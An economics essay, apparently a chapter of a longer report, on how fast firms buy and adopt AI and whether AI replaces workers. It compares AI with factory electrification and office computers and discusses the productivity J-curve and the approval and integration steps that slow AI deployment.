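McKinsey's results support the idea that a minority of businesses spend heavily on AI. The 6 percent of respondents who reported large gains from AI were twice as likely as others to be scaling coding agents, and about three times as likely to say that cost had limited their use of these agents. Tinkoff and colleagues add that the amount of text models process has grown faster than the price per unit of text has fallen.

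Businesses pay Anthropic and OpenAI roughly $95 billion a year, which is a record but only about 0.2 percent of the world's wage bill. That revenue could grow several times over while most firms still did little with AI.

Growth from existing customers can be fast, because they don't have to approve a new supplier before using more AI. But it depends on a narrow group of firms with limited budgets. In McKinsey's survey, 28 percent of respondents said that AI took more than 10 percent of their organization's technology budget. If a firm at 10 percent increased its AI spending fivefold, AI would take half of that budget, and a second fivefold increase would bring it to two and a half times the budget. Long before then, the firm would have to pay for AI with money it now spends on wages, or stop increasing its use.

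### Has AI replaced workers?

So far, AI seems to be helping most employees who use it do their existing jobs. In Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate. According to Gallup, only 14 percent of employees at organizations that have introduced AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there.

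Replacement could be happening at the hiring stage instead. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5 percent) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. The report describes the missing workers as "not being hired in the first place". Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, write that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but barely changed in the economy as a whole.

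This would be important evidence if AI were the cause, because AI labor revenue includes what firms spend on AI instead of hiring. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. RAISE US also has an interest in the question, since it exists to help workers through AI disruption and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

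The timing is evidence against AI being the main cause of the early decline. White-collar employment began to fall in spring 2023, and OpenAI's annualized revenue reached only $1 billion during that year. If a white-collar worker earns $80,000 and AI costs a fifth as much, $1 billion a year would pay for the work of about 60,000 people worldwide. At that price, the work of 1.5 million people would cost $24 billion a year. Today's revenue is easily large enough for AI to account for that many jobs, but this shows only that it is possible.

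Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the main white-collar industries cut jobs over three years while their output kept growing. Firms could have been replacing people with AI or cutting staff they had not needed. In *Frozen job ladder*, economists at the Canadian bank RBC find the biggest shortfalls in finance, insurance and information, where they would expect AI to matter most, but consider it too early to blame AI. They point out that productivity was growing by only 0.8 percent a year, compared with more than 3 percent when computers and the internet spread widely.

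Comparing occupations gives a different result. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the asset manager Apollo, used records of what people do with Claude to identify which of 321 occupations were most exposed to AI. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations was 6.7 percent lower than in the others, but the study detected no effect on employment. Its data end in 2025, so they miss most of the period in which firms began giving agents large amounts of programming.

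Managers' accounts also suggest that replacement has been limited. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14 percent reported that it had done so, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39 percent. If respondents are overestimating by the same proportion as last time, about 17 percent will report cuts in 2027.

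## How long did factories take to adopt electricity, and offices computers?

US factories took about 35 years to get half of their power from electric motors, and output per worker rose sharply only after that. Businesses bought more and more computers through the 1970s and 1980s, but US productivity growth didn't pick up until the second half of the 1990s. People who expect AI to spread slowly, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, often point to this history. It is good evidence that firms need years to reorganize their work around a new technology, but much weaker evidence that AI labor revenue will grow slowly, because the companies that sold power, motors and computers earned money long before their customers became more productive.

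### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and how one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

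Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Early adopters usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

During the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft. A department could then stop its machines without stopping those of other departments, and it no longer had to be in line with the main shaft. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so this saved less than 1 percent of the total.

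A few manufacturers went further and put a motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive. With no shafts overhead, they could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, move heavy parts by crane, and let in more light. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia professor, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts, but they explain why owners eventually cared more about factory layout than about saving coal.

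Unit drive still took decades to spread. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign their products, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models. Cheap power from utilities was also slow to arrive. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity.

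Few owners would scrap a working steam plant early, so utilities found it easier to sell to people building new factories. Some utilities also gave customers a lot of help. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for some uses in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its overhead shafts until 1962.

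The table uses Devine's figures. Motor capacity is the electric share multiplied by factories' total capacity for driving machinery.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Electric motor capacity (horsepower) | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | under 0.5 million | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 million | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 million | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.7 million | 220 |

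Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 percent. Output per hour then rose by 72 percent over the next ten years.

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). He returned to the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). A new technology spreads as it improves, and it improves partly because people use it, so both can take a long time. Its effect on the whole economy is also small at first. If the share of factories using a cost-saving machine doubles from 5% to 10%, only another 5% of factories benefit. David shows that the largest effect on productivity growth comes only after half of the potential users have adopted the technology.

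David found that the spread of unit drive was strongly associated with the productivity surge of the 1920s. That doesn't prove electricity caused all of it, because factories also mechanized materials handling in that decade, partly with electric cranes.

### Why computers took so long to raise productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US output per hour grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, but by only 1.3 percent a year from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8 percent from 1988 to 1996. Economists called this the productivity paradox.

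David's explanation was that computers were at about the stage that electric motors had reached in 1900. Computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that US businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, 13.8 percent in 1990 and 18.4 percent in 1992. Those estimates count a better computer as more equipment, so they rise faster than the number of machines. David also argued that the statistics missed some of the benefits, such as airline reservation desks that stayed open all night.

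The economist Daniel Sichel had a simpler explanation for computers' small effect on growth, which didn't depend on a delay. Computer hardware and software earned about 1.6 percent of national income, and the amount in use grew by about 16 percent a year, so they could add only about 0.26 percentage points to yearly growth. The same reasoning applies to AI today, because Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is only about 0.1 percent of world output. Even very satisfied customers would barely affect the statistics.

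Productivity growth then rose to 2.7 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, about twice the average of the previous 25 years, according to an early version (2000) of Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's *Computing Productivity*. Growth-accounting studies put computers' contribution to output growth at about 1 percentage point a year in the late 1990s, up from 0.3 points in the 1970s and 1980s. But the economist Robert Gordon argued that the gains came largely from industries that made computers, and that there was little evidence of gains in industries that used them.

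*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) studied 527 large US firms between 1987 and 1994. It compared the growth of each firm's stock of computers with the growth in output that its labor and other equipment could not explain. Over one year, computers earned about a normal return on their cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the contribution grew because firms spent those years changing how they worked.

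Errors in the data could explain some of the difference, because they distort one-year changes more than seven-year changes. The data also cover only seven years, so the study can't show whether the gains kept growing after that.

*Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) describes one such delay at a medical products manufacturer it calls MacroMed. The company bought flexible computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of products. Workers had learned on the old equipment to avoid stopping a machine to change products. They ran the new machines the same way, and unfinished goods piled up. Managers eventually moved the equipment to a new site with young, handpicked employees who had not learned the old habits. Productivity rose so much that the managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

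MacroMed's rivals could buy similar machines but would have had to work out the new methods themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report evidence from stock prices that such work was expensive. For each dollar of computer equipment, large firms had another $4 to $19 of assets that did not appear on the balance sheet, such as new procedures, custom software and trained staff. Economists later included these assets in a formal model, the productivity J-curve.

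But some computer systems paid off quickly. Baxter, a hospital supplier, spent about $30 million on an electronic ordering system that replaced handwritten purchase orders costing $25 to $35 each. The system saved $10 million to $15 million a year and cost about $3 million a year to run, so it would have paid for itself in two to four years. Baxter gained more when it began managing hospitals' stockrooms, but the earlier savings didn't depend on that. A firm can likewise profit from giving AI one well-defined task long before reorganizing a department.

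### Have adoption lags become shorter?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. In the 2008 version of the paper, they calculated that the adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. The lag shrank at nearly the same rate before and after 1950, so digital technology can't be the only reason for the trend.

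Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, but it varied greatly:

| Technology | Year of invention used in the study | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
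| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The choice of starting dates makes the recent decline in adoption times look steeper than it was. Fink and colleagues count 4G from its first commercial launch, but solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a prototype. They also measure 4G by how many people live within reach of a network, not how many use it. Still, personal computers and the internet reached countries much faster than electricity did, and the differences in starting dates are too small to explain that.

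Generative AI reached users with almost no lag. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. It ran on networks and devices that people already had. Technologies that need their own networks, such as electric cars, which need charging stations, still spread slowly.

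These lags end when a country first uses a technology, which can be long before most of its firms depend on it. Electric motors were in US factories about a year after Edison first sold power, but they didn't supply half of factory power until 1919. Similarly, four years after ChatGPT reached almost every country, only about a quarter of US businesses use AI.

### Revenue, adoption and productivity

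Sellers' revenue, adoption and users' productivity each began to rise after a different delay, but forecasts based on the history of electricity often treat the three delays as one.

| | Sellers' revenue | Adoption | Users' productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in US factories | Power sales began in 1882 | Half of factory power by 1919 | Surged in the 1920s |
| Computers in US businesses | Rose through the 1970s and 1980s | 18 percent of equipment services in 1992 | Growth picked up after 1995 |
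| AI | Run rate of $131 billion for the two largest sellers by October 2026 | About a quarter of US firms by December 2026 | No clear effect yet |

Motor makers sold a great deal before the productivity surge. By 1919, factories already had 46 percent of the motor capacity they would have in 1929.

The growth of utilities' sales to factories can be estimated from Devine's and David's figures. Between 1909 and 1919, the share of factories' motor capacity that ran on purchased power rose from 36 to 57 percent. Total motor capacity more than tripled, so the capacity running on purchased power grew about fivefold, from 1.7 million to 8.9 million horsepower. The real price of electricity fell by about 60 percent over the same decade. If each motor used as much electricity as before, and the price factories paid for it fell in line with the average, utilities' real revenue from factories roughly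 doubled. Factories' output per hour rose by only 12 percent over the decade.

Computer makers had a similar experience. A study cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that service industries' investment in computers per white-collar worker rose several hundred percent between 1977 and 1989, while measured output per worker hardly changed. By 1997, US purchases of computer hardware were about $120 billion, or 1.4 percent of GDP.

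Customers kept buying computers partly because they expected to get better at using them. David adds that employers felt they had to provide computers as standard office equipment, and that each new version of the software needed a more powerful machine. Support, training and other expenses could bring the total cost of owning a personal computer to ten times its purchase price. Slow reorganization therefore didn't stop firms from buying computers, although it used up money they might otherwise have spent on more of them.

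AI sellers can benefit from the same willingness to pay early. The surveys fit this pattern so far, since AI sales are rising much faster than the share of companies that report any effect on profit. But customers who pay for AI mainly because they expect later gains can back out more easily than a factory that had already bought its motors.

AI revenue that replaces wages should arrive closer to the productivity gain. If a firm pays for AI instead of a worker and produces just as much, its output per worker rises immediately. So a seller could have large revenue long before its customers become more productive only if much of that revenue comes from AI that helps employees or that firms are still trying out.

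Reorganizing factories also increased sales of electric motors. A manufacturer that moved from group drive to unit drive needed motors with several times the total horsepower to run the same machines. Similarly, a firm that redesigns a department around AI agents might buy far more AI than one that gives each employee a chatbot. If so, AI revenue can grow early on without much reorganization, but the largest sales will come only after firms reorganize.

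### How well does the comparison fit AI?

When David compared computers to electricity, the economist Jack Triplett objected that computers had become cheaper much faster than electricity had, so the speed at which one was adopted was a poor guide to the other. David replied with Sichel's estimates, in which the real price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, and the real price of electric power by 7.0 percent a year from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought Sichel had underestimated the fall in computer prices. David answered that bulkier software used up much of the extra computing power.

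Triplett has the better case on prices. In the period David considered most comparable, 1892 to about 1902, the price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year, although it fell much faster afterward. David replies more convincingly that cheap power was only one of the things manufacturers needed, and that the pace of change depended on how easily they could alter everything else, including buildings, machines and working methods.

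David also found that electric motors and computers had spread at almost the same rate in their early years, about 26 percent a year. But the figure for computers relies on extending a trend from the early 1990s to 1997, and David warned that such close matches are probably coincidences. David thought the history of electricity could explain why productivity gains might take a long time, but couldn't be used to predict when they would come or to guarantee that they would.

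Several causes of the delay in electrification don't apply to AI. Firms don't need new buildings or wiring to use it, and they don't have to scrap a steam engine that still has years of life left. They can also start with one task and pay only for what they use.

The direct saving from AI is also much larger than the saving from electricity was. Driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of a factory's production costs, so halving that cost would have saved less than 5 percent. Suppose wages are 60 percent of a modern firm's costs, and it gives a tenth of its work to AI that costs a fifth as much as the workers. It saves 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 5 percent of its total costs, without changing how it does the other nine-tenths. Manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get most of the benefit of electricity, but a firm can get a large benefit from AI just by replacing some of its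 labor, provided the AI can do the work.

The best argument on the other side is MacroMed, which already had working new machines but didn't benefit from them because of its employees' habits. Even with existing networks and devices, firms that use AI will still have to decide who checks its work, which decisions it may make, and what the people who used to do the work will do instead.

AI's rapid improvement could shorten or lengthen this reorganization. A capable AI could write new procedures, connect old software and train staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory. But David observed that constant changes in computer software made it hard for offices to settle into efficient routines. A firm that expects much better AI in three months has a reason to put off redesigning its work around the current version.

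Even if firms adopt AI much faster than factories adopted electricity, adoption might still be too slow for a short takeoff. The electric share of factory power rose from under 5 percent to 53 percent between 1899 and 1919. That share is roughly comparable to the share of suitable work that firms have handed over to AI. If the AI share rose ten times as fast, the same change would take two years. The share would grow about 3.3-fold a year, which is close to the recent growth of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue. In a six-month takeoff, it would grow only about 1.8-fold.

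## What is the productivity J-curve, and does it hold back spending on AI?

The productivity J-curve is a dip in a firm's measured productivity while it builds the know-how that a new technology requires, followed by a rise once it puts that know-how to use. Studies of US factories and large US companies have found signs of such a dip among firms adopting AI, although they can't show that AI caused it. Firms pay for AI while they are still reorganizing, so the dip delays their gains but not necessarily AI sellers' revenue. It holds revenue back only where firms run out of money, patience or staff before the gains arrive. This has probably happened at some firms, but total spending on AI has kept growing very fast.

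### What the statistics miss

Economists measure productivity growth by elimination. They start with the growth of output and subtract whatever growth in capital (such as buildings, machines and software) and labor can explain:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labor's share of income × labor growth)

If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labor by 1 percent, and capital earns a third of all income, productivity growth is 3 − 1.33 − 0.67, or 1 percent. Economists call this remainder total factor productivity growth.

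*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the know-how that firms build around a general-purpose technology, an input that company accounts and national statistics mostly leave out. Early on, employees spend time building this know-how. The firm doesn't sell it, so the statistics leave out that part of the firm's output, and the firm appears to produce less with the same number of people. Later, the know-how helps produce goods that the firm does sell. The statistics include those goods but not the know-how used to make them, so the extra output appears as higher productivity.

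Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's 2018 draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* combines the two errors in one equation. In simplified form:

true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = know-how built this year as a share of output × (growth in the amount built each year − growth in the total stock of know-how)

Suppose firms build know-how worth 2 percent of output in a year. If the amount they build each year is growing by 50 percent and their total stock of know-how by 20 percent, measured productivity growth is too low by 0.02 × (50 − 20), or 0.6 percentage points. Years later, the annual amount might be growing by only 5 percent and the stock by 15 percent. If new know-how were still worth 2 percent of output, measured growth would then be 0.2 points too high. The error disappears once both grow at the same rate.

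### The two errors at one company

A hypothetical company has 100 employees, who each produce $100,000 of output a year. It wants AI agents to handle customers' orders. For two years, ten employees stop their usual work to rewrite procedures, connect software and train colleagues. The know-how they build each year costs $1 million in lost output and adds $500,000 a year to output from the following year. The table leaves out the company's payments for the AI.

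| Year | Output the statistics count | Know-how built (not counted) | Output due to earlier know-how | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | $0 | $0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $9.5 million | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | $11.0 million | $0 | $1.0 million | 110 | 100 |
| 4 | $11.0 million | $0 | $1.0 million | 110 | 100 |

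In Year 1, measured productivity falls by 10 percent because nobody counts the know-how as output. By Year 3, it is 10 percent above where it started because nobody counts the know-how as an input, either. True productivity never changes in this example. The company ends up producing more per employee, but only because it first invested $2 million in know-how that doesn't appear in its accounts.

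Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their model to the know-how that US firms had built around computer hardware and software, and estimated that the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure. If that gap had built up evenly since 1961, when the data in the 2018 draft begin, it would have added about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth each year. A positive gap also means that, for computers, the missing output still outweighed the missing input in 2017, decades after businesses began buying them.

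Nobody records how much firms spend on know-how, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the model attributes the excess to know-how and to the cost of putting new equipment to use. The estimate therefore depends on investors valuing companies correctly. If they had overpriced technology shares, the estimate would be too high.

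### Does productivity dip in factories that adopt AI?

In the model, the dip is largely an accounting error. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also looks for real losses, using mandatory Census Bureau surveys of US manufacturers. Its main survey covers 2021, before ChatGPT, so "AI" here means technologies such as machine vision for quality control. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent of about 28,500 surveyed plants used AI.

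McElheran and colleagues scored each plant on how much AI it used, then compared plants with similar size, industry, age, equipment, other software and management practices. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a plant and the average) were 1.33 percent less productive. Without those controls, plants that used more AI looked more productive, probably because well-equipped plants tend to be more productive and to use more AI.

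The survey can't record everything that makes one plant better than another, so McElheran and colleagues tried a second method. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier used about 8 percent more AI than the rest. If AI expertise affects productivity only by leading plants to use more AI, comparing the two groups should show AI's effect. By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered productivity by about 44 percent. They think this figure applies to plants on the verge of adopting AI, not to typical users.

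Even for those plants, 44 percent is hard to believe. Only about 12 percent of managers named a lack of expertise, and many of the others may have faced a different barrier, such as cost. Because the two groups differed so little in their use of AI, any unrelated difference in productivity between them would greatly distort the estimate. An abstract on the Census Bureau's page for *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* mentions "causal evidence", but the abstract of the December 2025 version no longer does. In that version, McElheran and colleagues write that they are not aiming for definitive causal estimates.

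They found other signs of real disruption. Plants that used more AI held more unfinished goods, as MacroMed did when it installed its new machines. These plants also bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants had the largest losses. About half of those losses were associated with abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as tracking production targets.

The evidence for a later recovery is thinner. Between 2017 and 2021, firms that used more AI added jobs while manufacturing as a whole lost them. Among younger plants, those that used more AI had about 2 percent higher growth in output per worker. But these comparisons include only firms that survived. The surveys also don't show when each plant adopted AI, and the performance data end in 2022, so McElheran and colleagues couldn't track an individual plant's productivity as it fell and then recovered.

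A plant's losses may also overstate its owner's losses. Plants that didn't use AI were about 40 percent more productive per worker if other plants in their company did use it, though this estimate comes from the same doubtful second method.

### Are companies less profitable early on?

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), Yu, Fleming and colleagues studied 510 of the largest US public companies from 2016 to 2025. They extracted every paragraph about AI from the companies' annual reports to regulators and used the language model GPT-5-mini to score each company's adoption from 1 (none) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11 percent of companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4. Two-thirds of those companies were in the technology sector.

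They then compared each company's net profit margin (profit as a share of sales) with its own margin in other years, after allowing for changes that affected all companies. Across all companies, they summarize the result as profitability 1 to 3 percent lower in the early stages than with no adoption, and around 6 percent higher with deep adoption. These are percentage points of margin, so a company that earned $12 on every $100 of sales would earn $9 to $11 in the early stages and about $18 after deep adoption. Splitting the companies by sector gives a less tidy picture:

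| Stage of adoption | Difference in margin, technology companies | Difference in margin, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | +2.8 points | −1.7 points |
| Pilot | +2.7 points | −2.7 points |
| Used in production | +4.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Deep adoption | +5.0 points | +12.6 points |

Only companies outside technology show a dip, and it is statistically significant only at the pilot stage. Even that result loses significance when Yu and colleagues compare companies with others in the same sector and year. The gain from deep adoption remains significant in that comparison, but outside technology it is based on only 19 companies. Adopters did not have higher revenue per employee at any stage.

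Yu and colleagues say their results are correlations. Profitable companies may simply have more money to spend on AI. The scoring could also produce part of the result. A company gets a 5 only if AI is central to its "strategy and financial performance", so companies already profiting from AI are more likely to get one. Several companies that scored 5, including AMD and Broadcom, sell chips for AI. Their profits could rise because other companies are buying AI, even if they gained nothing from using it themselves.

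The largest reported dip is at US banks, where *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) estimates that adopting generative AI lowered return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' investment) by 4.28 percentage points. The drop was 5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 points at the largest quarter of banks. But Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter if its filings mentioned generative AI, and dated the change from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Several regional banks failed the following spring after interest rates rose sharply, and the same pressures could have lowered smaller banks' profits regardless of AI.

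Together, these studies make an early dip plausible, particularly for older factories and for companies outside technology. They don't reliably estimate how deep it is or how long it lasts.

### Sellers earn money during the dip

Suppose the company in the example pays $200,000 a year for AI, starting in Year 1. By the end of Year 2, it has lost $1.5 million of output and paid its AI supplier $400,000, so it is $1.9 million worse off. It doesn't recover that money until Year 5. The supplier receives $200,000 every year, including the first two, when AI seems to be failing.

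If thousands of companies started adopting AI in the same year, AI revenue would rise immediately, but the companies' measured productivity would fall. An economist who looked only at productivity might conclude that firms had hardly adopted AI. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence of weak AI sales, just as they were for electric motors and computers.

Payments to AI companies are part of the dip. Yu and colleagues found no link between AI adoption and capital spending, probably because most companies buy AI as a service instead of building their own systems. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over several years, but a fee for an AI service usually lowers profit in the year the company uses it. Spending more on AI before it brings benefits therefore makes a company's early results look worse.

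### How the dip could reduce spending

A fixed budget is one limit on AI spending. The company in the example spends $1 million a year on building know-how and $200,000 on AI. If both come from a fixed budget of $1.2 million, the AI supplier gets only a sixth. The five-to-one ratio of know-how to AI spending is near the low end of what Brynjolfsson and Hitt found for computers. In the 2021 factory survey, about 43 percent of plant managers named cost as a barrier to using AI, far more than named a lack of expertise. Cheaper AI would help such firms only a little if most of the cost is reorganization.

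Managers may also lose patience. At the end of Year 1, the example company's measured productivity is down by 10 percent, and a manager who has to meet a yearly profit target might cancel the project. The supplier would then lose $200,000 a year, and the company would never get the gain it had half paid for. Usage-based pricing makes canceling easier.

Investors can push managers the other way. Yu and colleagues mention the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose by more than 600 percent after it announced it would rebrand as NewBird AI. A company may keep paying for AI it can't use well because its shareholders or customers expect it to have some.

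Shortages of staff could last longer than shortages of money. The ten employees in the example have to know how the company handles orders, so outsiders can't easily replace them. If the same team reorganizes ten departments one at a time, spending two years on each, the work will take 20 years. AI capable enough to do the team's work could shorten this a great deal. Until then, the company can buy chatbots for everyone at once, but it can hand whole processes over to AI only as fast as the team can redesign them.

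### Did failed pilots reduce spending?

The best-known claim about weak early returns is that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

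The figure is about AI tools built for a particular task. About 60 percent of organizations had evaluated such a tool, 20 percent had reached a pilot, and 5 percent had put one into use with a marked and lasting benefit. The 95 percent therefore includes organizations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was about 75 percent. Far more organizations, about 40 percent, had put general-purpose chatbots into use.

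Critics objected to the small, non-random sample and to a definition of success that relied on reports from users and executives. They also pointed out that NANDA had an interest in the conclusion, since the report recommended the kind of agents that NANDA's own technology supports. The researchers also looked for a return about six months after the pilot, when a company on a J-curve could still be in the dip. A project with no return at that point may be a failure or an unfinished investment, and readers can't tell which from the report.

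Still, the claim is a useful test of whether disappointing returns quickly lead firms to spend less, because many executives and investors heard it in August 2025. Over the following year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold and OpenAI's almost tripled, even though McKinsey found hardly any change in the share of companies reporting that AI had raised their profit.

That is good evidence that weak average returns don't stop total spending from growing, but much weaker evidence about the firms whose pilots failed. Much of the growth probably came from software teams, which could see within weeks whether a coding agent was useful. An insurer could have canceled a failed project without visibly changing the total.

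This may be happening at smaller organizations. In McKinsey's survey, they were no more likely to have moved agents beyond pilots than a year earlier, unlike large organizations. They have less money and fewer spare staff to get them through a dip, although they may also have fewer uses for agents.

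## What must a firm change before AI can do a worker's job?

A large firm has to approve the AI, connect it to the firm's data and software, redesign the work around it and retrain the staff who remain. At four British hospitals, approving and connecting a single AI tool took 17 to 20 months. An AI company can sell trials and chatbot licenses early in this process, but it gets little of the money the firm now spends on wages until the firm has redesigned the work. AI companies are spending billions of dollars to speed up these changes, and AI can do some of the integration.

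### One deployment, step by step

Suppose a large insurer employs 500 people to settle car insurance claims and wants AI agents to settle the simple ones.

1. The head of claims asks for a budget and has to show that the agents will save more than they cost.
2. Lawyers negotiate the contract and check what the AI company may do with customers' personal data.
3. Security staff decide which systems the agents may read and whether they may make payments.
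4. Engineers connect the agents to the claims records, which may be in software that is decades old.
5. Managers decide which claims the agents settle alone, which go to a person, and who checks the results.
6. Claims handlers learn to take over difficult cases and correct the agents' mistakes.
7. The insurer cuts jobs or stops filling vacancies, which frees part of its wage bill to pay for AI.

An insurer might pay for a small trial of AI agents once security staff agree, but it won't use them for most claims until managers redesign the work. If it never changes its staffing, the agents are an extra cost.

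Amodei told Patel that large companies go through similar steps before they adopt Claude Code. Their leaders might have to decide that it is worth $50 million, then plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. He added that many large customers find Claude Code so productive that they shortcut their usual purchasing process, and that they move much faster than when Anthropic sold them only basic access to its models. The length of the process therefore depends partly on how much the customer wants the product.

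### How long approval and connection take

Amodei said only that large companies adopt such products "many months" later than startups. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives exact dates for five hospitals in England and Wales as they introduced a tool that looks for spinal fractures in existing CT scans.

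| Hospital | Months from contract to data-protection approval | Months from approval to first scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| D | 13 | withdrew | |
| E | 6 | 13 | 19 |

Hospital A signed its contract late, so Vijjhalwar and colleagues counted from April 2022, when the others signed. The two hospitals that approved the tool fastest then took the longest to connect it, so quick approval saved little time overall. Each hospital had only one person handling data-protection questions, often with nobody to cover holidays or illness. The five hospitals together asked for 17 kinds of document, but only one kind was required by all of them. Hospital D, the only one whose lead clinician had introduced AI before, withdrew after its staff raised new concerns about liability and purchasing.

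A larger program was also late. NHS England gave 66 hospital trusts £21 million for AI that helps read chest scans, and expected the first trusts to start using it in December 2023. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) report in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* that 24 trusts were using it by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. Losing bidders disputed the choice of supplier, some trusts insisted on signing their own contracts, and busy staff had little time to prepare.

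Most companies should be able to approve AI faster than hospitals, which handle patient data and follow public purchasing rules. But these hospitals were adding narrow tools to existing jobs. In the chest program, staff had to assess each scan themselves before looking at the AI's result. The dates therefore leave out most of the job redesign and staffing changes, which could take a company longer than approval.

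### Changes that pay only when made together

*The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how firms are organized, defines two changes as complementary if doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used a model of complementary changes to explain why manufacturers were moving from mass production to flexible equipment, faster responses to customers and new forms of organization. In their model, a firm's best choice can be to jump from one whole system to another, because the mathematics doesn't assume that profit changes smoothly as the firm adjusts.

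The next table shows how the insurer's yearly profit might change if it buys AI agents, redesigns the work, or does both.

| | Old way of working | Redesigned work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | $0 | −$3 million |
| AI agents | −$2 million | +$10 million |

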